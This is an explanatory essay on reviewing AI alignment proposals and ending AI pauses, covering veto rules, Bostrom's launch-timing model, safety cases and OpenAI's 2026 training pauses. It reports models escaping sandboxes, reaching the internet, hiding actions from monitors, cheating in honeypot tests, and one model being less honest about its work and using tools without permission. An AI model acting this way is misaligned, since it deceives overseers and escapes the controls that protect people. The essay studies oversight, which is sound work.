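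The Challenger engineers had found the flaw, but their objection failed because they had to prove it. If reviewers of an alignment proposal had the same burden, a flaw they hadn't noticed would certainly get through. Comparing Challenger with Kelsey's case is selective, though. People remember Kelsey because the drug was dangerous, and an official who kept a safe and useful drug off the market for the same reason would be much less famous.

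Requiring positive evidence helps only if flawed proposals are less likely than sound ones to supply it. Suppose half of sound proposals can make the required case, but only 5% of flawed ones can. Passing then multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by ten, even if reviewers haven't seen any of the flaws. Some flawed proposals will still pass, as the encryption scheme OCB2 did with its proof of security.

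### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Some flaws are known to a few researchers but not to the people in charge. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and government officials can understand it and are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders may deploy an AI without solving such a problem because they don't see that anything is missing.

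Dai concludes that if legible problems keep leaders from deploying AI, solving those problems brings deployment closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Successful research on legible problems could therefore do harm. Dai thinks that explaining an illegible problem to decision-makers is almost as good as solving it, since they will then wait for a solution.

One commenter doubted that leaders would stop even for problems they could see. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler in July 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. The same commenter suggested that legible problems might be more important, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. Another commenter was suspicious of condemning useful research because of how other people might respond to it, but also thought that progress on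 legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. Dai replied that the case against advancing AI capabilities also depends partly on how other people respond.

The distinction matters for who should hold a veto, even if Dai is wrong about which research to do. Suppose only one of the five reviewers has the background to recognise a certain flaw, and that reviewer objects to it 80% of the time. The other four each object 10% of the time, as they would to a sound proposal. The table compares three ways of giving the reviewers power.

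| Rule | Proposals with this flaw blocked | Sound proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 4% | 1% |
| Any of the five can veto | 87% | 41% |
| Only the specialist can veto | 80% | 10% |

Majority rule nearly always overrules the one person who understands the problem. Giving everyone a veto fixes this but blocks many sound proposals. A veto for the specialist alone catches almost as many flaws and blocks far fewer sound proposals, but it is hard to know in advance who the specialist is. Leaders who can't see a problem will also struggle to recognise the people who can, and may appoint reviewers whose concerns they already share.

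A panel could hold vetoes in several fields, including some that leaders consider unimportant, but each extra veto would block more proposals that are sound. Another approach, suggested by one of Dai's replies, is to convince decision-makers that there are probably problems they can't see, and that they shouldn't decide based only on the ones they can. An official who accepted this would ask for a positive case, as Kelsey did, and would not approve a proposal just because no one had objected to it.

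### Designs for a stronger review

Governments or companies could combine these rules with several practical measures. Each helps with a different weakness.

Separate review teams can keep one influential person's mistake from spreading to everyone else. The teams would work without contact at first and write down their conclusions before comparing them. Sharing evidence too early makes the teams less independent, but if they never share it, one team may keep an objection that another could easily answer. The main weakness is that separate teams can still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

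Paying people to find flaws would attract critics whom no official had thought to appoint. But rewards tend to direct effort towards flaws that people expect to find. A researcher who estimates a 2% chance of winning a $1 million prize after a year's work would expect to earn $20,000 on average, and will probably choose an easier target. Judges also have to decide which findings deserve payment, and may reject a flaw that is hard to understand. An unclaimed prize is weak evidence of safety unless the organisers know how hard people tried.

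Reviewers could also qualify for a veto by finding planted errors, which would help to identify the specialist in the last table. As in an auditing game, the test would need harmless decoys and could cover only flaws that somebody had thought to plant. A panel chosen this way might become very good at catching familiar mistakes but lose the occasional member who notices new ones.

A waiting period between approval and use gives critics time to look for flaws in the final version of a proposal. It does little if everyone treats the approval as settled and moves on. A fixed period also can't be adjusted to what people learn during it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models a sequence of safety tests in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk of causing a catastrophe. In his model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps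 passing and wait longer if it fails.

Such tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at showing that a system is safe. A system with a constant 10% risk of failing each test would be about 19 times as likely to pass five in a row as one with a 50% risk, but less than twice as likely as one with a 20% risk. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

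Staged deployment limits the damage from a mistake by starting with few users, few powers and a way to switch the system off. Developers expand the system's use only if nothing goes wrong, and return to the previous stage if something does. This works well for flaws that appear early and can be undone, but badly for an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction, because every stage before the last will look successful.

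A small first stage can also be irreversible. Bostrom and colleagues describe how Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Developers therefore need to know that they can reverse a stage before they begin it, and reviewers should ask for positive evidence of this too.

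### The cost of blocking a sound proposal

All these measures take time, and a rule that blocks 41% of sound proposals would waste some of the best work done during a pause. About 170,000 people die every day, and if superintelligence could cure most diseases, some people would die because of the delay. Bostrom compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

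His simplest calculation counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

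This holds for any x below about 97%. But people can also wait for the risk to fall, so Bostrom then asks when they should launch. In the basic version of his model, people die at a yearly rate m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one, and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate r. Setting the gain from further waiting equal to its cost gives the risk at which to launch:

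(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Bostrom uses 1/40 for m0 and 1/1,400 for m1. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the model is when the risk has fallen to 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that takes a little over nine years. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best time is when it reaches about 3%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best time is at 69%, because people would die waiting for small improvements.

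These results are far from the 99% confidence that a review had to reach in earlier examples. In the model, once reviewers have found every flaw they can see, further review stops reducing the risk, so r approaches zero and the acceptable risk rises towards 97%. A stalled review would therefore be a reason to launch unless the remaining risk was extremely high, even though hidden flaws might remain.

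Bostrom's fuller models lead to less extreme recommendations. Valuing future years less than present ones usually lengthens the recommended wait before launch, while expecting a much better life afterwards shortens it. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, so he favours moving quickly to that stage and then pausing before full deployment, often for a few months or years.

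One of his simplifications, a constant death rate of 1 in 40 (2.5%) a year, overstates the harm of waiting at first. In a population of about 8.2 billion, 62 million deaths a year is less than 0.8%. With that lower death rate and risk falling by 10% a year, the same formula implies waiting until the risk is about 6%. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the harm from waiting would increase during a long pause.

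The larger disagreement is about whether to count future generations. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that he left them out and that an overall judgement would have to include other factors. He also cites his earlier work, which showed that when future people are counted, very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Blocking a sound proposal for ten years would delay its benefits by ten years, while accepting a flawed one could prevent all future generations from existing.

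Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation also misrepresents people alive today. He doubts that many would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and says that many also care about future generations. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Such a vote could show whether people would accept a known risk, but it would not reveal a hidden flaw. If voters were told that a flawed proposal was safe, they would be consenting to a different risk from the one they faced.

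Bostrom's best reply is that blocking a proposal may be harder to reverse than it seems. He warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, or drive development towards less careful groups. He compares repeated postponement to the behavior of a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. If officials can always ask for more evidence, they may never approve anything.

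Veto-holders can reduce this danger by stating in advance what evidence would satisfy them. But authors may then tailor their proposals to that standard, so reviewers would need to keep some of their tests secret.

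## How pauses end, and who can refuse in 2026

An exit condition is the test that an alignment proposal must pass before governments or companies lift a pause. Whoever writes one has to decide what evidence counts, who judges it and who can refuse to lift the pause. The main proposals for a pause differ on these points, and most leave at least one undecided.

### The conditions for lifting a pause

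The October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute would ban superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Requiring both is demanding, but the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether a consensus exists. "Broad" might mean 60% of scientists or 95%, and the result could depend on whether AI companies' researchers count. Scientists could also agree because they had all missed the same flaw, as cryptographers did with OCB2. Requiring public support would at least stop a small group of experts from accepting a risk on everyone else's behalf.

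Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt development until people can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with significant power over AI development could join later, but the number of parties needed to change the rules would stay small so that the council could react quickly. It could tighten the training limits soon after researchers found a more efficient way to train, but it could also loosen them quickly if its members lost patience.

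The council would need better judges than anyone has now. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, including regulators and international standards bodies. They consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Suppose the council would accept only a 0.1% chance that an approved method was flawed. With 24 flawed proposals for each sound one, its reviewers could wrongly accept only about one flawed proposal in 24,000.

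A pause by fewer countries would give reviewers much less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A newer proposal from OpenAI would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested in December 2026 that common standards should set this limit. It would rise as people gained confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities developed. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned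 system could escape human control if it were far beyond what people can understand, so the safeguards would have to cover human oversight as well as alignment.

OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Lower is better, and a model that always chose among eight equally likely words would have a perplexity of 8. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more capable without crossing a threshold, unless other tests detected the improvement. OpenAI published its own models' figures, but outsiders can't verify them.

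The table compares these proposals with Plan A, the AI Futures Project's slow climb.

| Proposal | Condition for going ahead | Who judges | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Scientists and the public | No named body |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | People can build superintelligence safely | A council led by the United States and China | Council members |
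| Plan A | Near certainty that the AIs are aligned | The US and Chinese governments | Either government, while the treaty holds |
| OpenAI's proposal | Adequate safeguards at each threshold | Left open | Left open |

### Plan A and its critics

Under Plan A, companies have to publish their research throughout the slow climb and the pause that follows it from 2035 to 2040. Kokotajlo says the rules mostly restrict what people do with giant computing clusters and leave ideas unrestricted. This should help reviewers, because an outside critic could examine an alignment method, as Heawood examined Kempe's proof, years before anyone relied on it and without a company's permission.

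Publication would also spread methods for making AI more capable. One critic thinks researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Governments could not then make the algorithm secret again, and the pause would end without anyone approving an alignment proposal. Another reader considers this unlikely, estimating that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power. Plan A would also steer companies towards improving their AIs through larger training runs, which inspectors can see, rather than through better algorithms.

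The pause would become harder to enforce over time. A commenter estimated that better hardware and software would together make a given level of AI ability 100 to 1,000 times cheaper between 2035 and 2040. A system that cost $1 billion at the start would cost $1 million to $10 million at the end. The trends mentioned earlier lead to a similar estimate. If the price of computing power halves every 2.5 years and the computation needed falls threefold a year, the cost falls by a factor of 4 × 3^5, or about 970, in five years. Plan A's restrictions are meant to slow both trends, so this is closer to an upper estimate.

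Other critics doubt that officials would know how to make the many judgements the plan requires. One imagined an ordinary year in which a leading Indian company publishes a paper on training data that makes its AI smoother to use, and a lenient national regulator approves it. Some academics notice that the model seems subtly smarter, although no standard benchmark shows this. They write to the American AI safety institute, which is also receiving complaints that a European model is biased, that a Brazilian one is too persuasive and that a computing cluster in the ocean is harming fish. Meanwhile, the institute has to defend American companies against complaints from China and India.

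The academics in this story may have noticed a real danger, but the plan needs a procedure for telling their warning apart from the others and for deciding what happens if two governments disagree about it. Another reader objected that the American and Chinese leaders settle capability limits in a phone call, when international agreements usually depend on slower formal procedures. Plan A is a scenario, not a treaty, so it could reasonably leave many details for later. But the missing procedures matter because they would determine whether a lone objection reached anyone able to act on it.

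A full stop would face a different problem. If nobody can agree that its exit condition has been met, the least cautious developer could end the pause. One of Plan A's authors imagines that governments have chosen Plan S and dismantled the factories that make AI chips. By 2040, they are negotiating over how to restart AI development safely, openly and without giving one country too much power, but the talks seem likely never to succeed. Meanwhile, a secret project has improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold and is a few years from automating AI research. The author still thinks dismantling the factories might be as good as Plan A or better, but does not consider the outcome obvious either way.

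### Waiting for better reviewers

Some people would use a long pause to produce more capable reviewers. Altman and Brockman's proposal also allows the limits on AI to rise as human abilities develop, although that could happen in many ways, including through better tools and education.

One supporter of genetic enhancement thinks reproductive technologies could, in the first generation, very likely raise children's intelligence by two standard deviations, and probably by three to six. Someone two standard deviations above average is in the top 2.3% of the population. The main uncertainty is whether genetic effects on intelligence keep adding up at such high levels.

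The children would then have to grow up and learn the subject. If the technology were ready in 2035 and each child needed 25 years to become an expert reviewer, the first reviewers would start work around 2060. Plan A reaches superintelligence 20 years before that, so this approach suits only a pause lasting several decades. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but a researcher who once proposed a method now considers it far too optimistic without major advances in gene editing. One of Plan A's authors doubts that devices connecting brains to computers will add three or four standard deviations.

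More intelligent reviewers would probably find visible flaws faster, but they would raise the maximum confidence a review could justify only if they also recognised new kinds of flaw. They might not do so if they had all learned the same mistaken assumptions.

### What a safety case contains

Under most of these plans, the judges would need the argument for going ahead in a form they could examine. Engineers in other dangerous industries use safety cases for this, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

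A safety case has to state exactly what the AI system will do and where, what level of risk is acceptable, and why the evidence shows the risk is below that level. Researchers at Anthropic, who have sketched several, say a full one could run to hundreds of pages. They doubt anyone can guarantee an AI system's safety mathematically, but they want an argument that others can check, and ideally an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

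Suppose that a company wants to show that a training run is unlikely to harm anyone outside. The safety case might make three supporting claims, with made-up numbers:

- there is a 20% chance that the model attempts something dangerous during the run;
- its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, fails to contain 5% of such attempts;
- monitors fail to stop 10% of the escapes in time.

Multiplying these gives a 0.1% risk of harm. A reviewer could attack this result in several ways.

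1. The evidence may be wrong. If the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, a dangerous attempt might be certain, which would raise the risk to 0.5%.
2. The claims may depend on each other. A model able to escape a sandbox may also be good at evading monitors. If the monitors missed half of the escapes, the risk would be 0.5% even if the first claim were right, and 2.5% if both claims were wrong.
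3. The safety case may not cover everything the company plans to do. A model that is safe in a sandbox may be unsafe when employees use it for ordinary work.
4. It may omit a danger altogether. For example, agents in separate sandboxes might find a way to communicate.

The reviewer can do the first three by questioning what is written. Finding an omission is harder, and a hidden flaw in an alignment method would often be an omission.

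Reviewers can also challenge a proposal's timing. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff would then be expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour. That may be acceptable for a system that people can still contain, but a reviewer should ask how much damage a more capable one could do in that time.

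### OpenAI's call for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI ideally wants the documentation to amount to a safety case, but describes this as an aspiration because each new level of AI ability adds complexity that makes a safety case harder to establish than it is for aircraft or nuclear plants.

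OpenAI's initial guidelines cover training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several measures that answer the objections a reviewer might raise. Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which a run can't proceed. They should also have models from the training run attack the sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can edit. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use inside or outside the company.

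According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

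In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines and noted that they also call for written dissents explaining how a run might go wrong. He would give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff too, so that one level of management did not hold them all. He worried about relying on a list of known risks, and wanted every harmful attempt to count as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up. He did not think that following all the guidelines would give OpenAI an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

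A few days later, former OpenAI employee David Robinson published a harsher criticism. He had helped write the company's earlier safety policy and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that he accused OpenAI of relying too much on releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appeared. He wanted precautions more like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

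### Two pauses in ten weeks

In 2026 OpenAI paused, set conditions for resuming, decided that it had met them and started again. This is a small test of how well a developer can judge that it is safe to continue. The comparison with judging an alignment method for superintelligence is loose, because OpenAI's safeguards were mostly for containment and monitoring.

OpenAI had already paused use of one model before it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

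After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, and then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 18 August, OpenAI said that before starting that run it wanted to train and test at a smaller scale, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment.

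By then, OpenAI had attacked its own research environments to look for weaknesses and had begun to introduce stricter rules. It had designed the network controls so that a single compromised program would not be enough to reach the internet. For models above a certain level of ability, it now monitored all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools. It estimated that this added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

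OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, says the new safety and security requirements were in place first. It also reports a honeypot test, based on the July attack, that gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests with its usual safeguards off, while Astra never tried.

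On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

The second incident probably exposed a gap in safeguards that OpenAI had already judged adequate. The company had tightened its isolation rules, tested its environments by attacking them, and decided that large-scale training could continue, but its controls still let a model reach the internet. It is unclear whether the model came from the run that restarted on 28 August, and some other work was still moving to the stricter environments that month, so the incident does not prove that approving that run was a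 mistake.

OpenAI's findings during the second pause are stronger evidence. It sent teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, and they discovered previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings. The agents could use these weaknesses to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate across barriers meant to separate them. Unless the changes made in September introduced all of these weaknesses, the earlier search had missed some. But OpenAI said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding their activity from the monitors.

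The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a trial review earlier that year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards it relied on in practice, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

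Several different searches were therefore more useful than one, and AI agents found flaws that people had missed. But a real failure prompted the most thorough search, and OpenAI could make repairs only because that failure was small. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a month without failures after the October restart would also prove little.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out the simpler rule that frontier models should have no live internet access during training. Reviewers can check this rule more easily than a complicated set of permissions. It also protects against some routes that nobody has thought of, although the agents' success in September shows that a barrier around the whole cluster can also have flaws.

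### A flaw that tests did show

OpenAI also refused to release a model in September. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. She said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services even when that might be unsafe.

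The review worked because the tests measured these faults and OpenAI was willing to act on the results. Altman presented the decision as a normal one, since the model would not have been good for users. Such a model was easier to refuse than one that customers would love and whose danger was still hypothetical. The decision shows that a company can turn down a product with a visible flaw, but it is little evidence of how the company would treat one that had passed every test.

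It also shows how quickly a good result can go out of date. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. By the end of the month, the next version, GPT-6.1, had regressed, even though the gap between the two models was small compared with the gap to superintelligence.

OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later versions of GPT-6. The further training may remove the faults or only hide them from the existing tests. New tests that the training team had not seen would help show which had happened.

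### Who can block and who can only report

People inside the companies still hold most of the power to refuse. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its safety policy from April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards but has no veto. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The September guidelines would give each senior reviewer of a training run a veto. In November, OpenAI said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It also said that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, wording that would let OpenAI proceed without consulting the group.

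Other companies also rely on internal bodies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic planned to take high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that helps govern the company. Google DeepMind's safety councils could review and approve the response when a model reached a warning level. Anthropic also planned to identify the main risks from misalignment and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

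Companies can weaken such commitments themselves. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling it, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But by December, it had decided to delay the early training of new frontier models by six weeks, and it told reporters that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

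Outside evaluators can see more than they used to, but their main power is to publish. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its systems from within. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the arrangement with Apollo, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

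- training did not reward models for working against the company;
- demanding tests do not provoke models into doing so;
- models have not tried to do so during internal use;
- if a model reasoned about doing so, monitors would detect it.

Together, these claims form something like a safety case, and Apollo can challenge each one separately. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise to give outsiders the same access as employees.

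OpenAI presents these assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, according to Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor under such an agreement can warn the public or the board, but cannot make a company stop. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a standards body by early 2027. It could give reviewers a common test, but its standards could not block anything without some means of enforcement.

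Governments have more direct power but do not always have a clear standard for using it. In June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that the US government had in effect begun to license frontier models under a testing programme that was officially voluntary. Officials had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be limited to a small group of US companies at the officials' request. The essay said that nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to show to get approval, and predicted that officials would refuse every request until they had a standard.

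A government that refuses everything will block sound proposals along with those that have hidden flaws. It needs a way to decide when to approve one, or it may give in to commercial or political pressure. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September, so the refusals did not last.

In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use this power against a model on the European market, but the power would be much less useful against a company that trained a dangerous system elsewhere and had not yet offered it in Europe.

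Courts may also be able to stop a developer. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Some observers doubted that the request was compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

| Check | Can it block? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership | Yes | It can overrule its safety advisers |
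| Senior reviewers under OpenAI's guidelines | Yes, each of them | They all work for the company, which can change the rules |
| US government | Yes, in practice | No clear public standard in June 2026 |
| European Commission | Yes, on the European market | Little power over training elsewhere |
| Courts | Only if a judge grants an order | Uncertain legal grounds |
| Embedded evaluators | No, they report | Short assessments and some limits on publication |
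| White House Accord | No | Voluntary |

The bodies that know most about a model are therefore mostly those with the least independence or the least power. OpenAI's researchers can inspect a model's training in detail, but they work for the company. Apollo will see part of the same evidence, but its only power is to publish its conclusions. The European Commission is independent and can order a model off the market, but it would usually act after a company had trained the model. A refusal at that stage could come too late for an alignment method that has to work on the first critical try.
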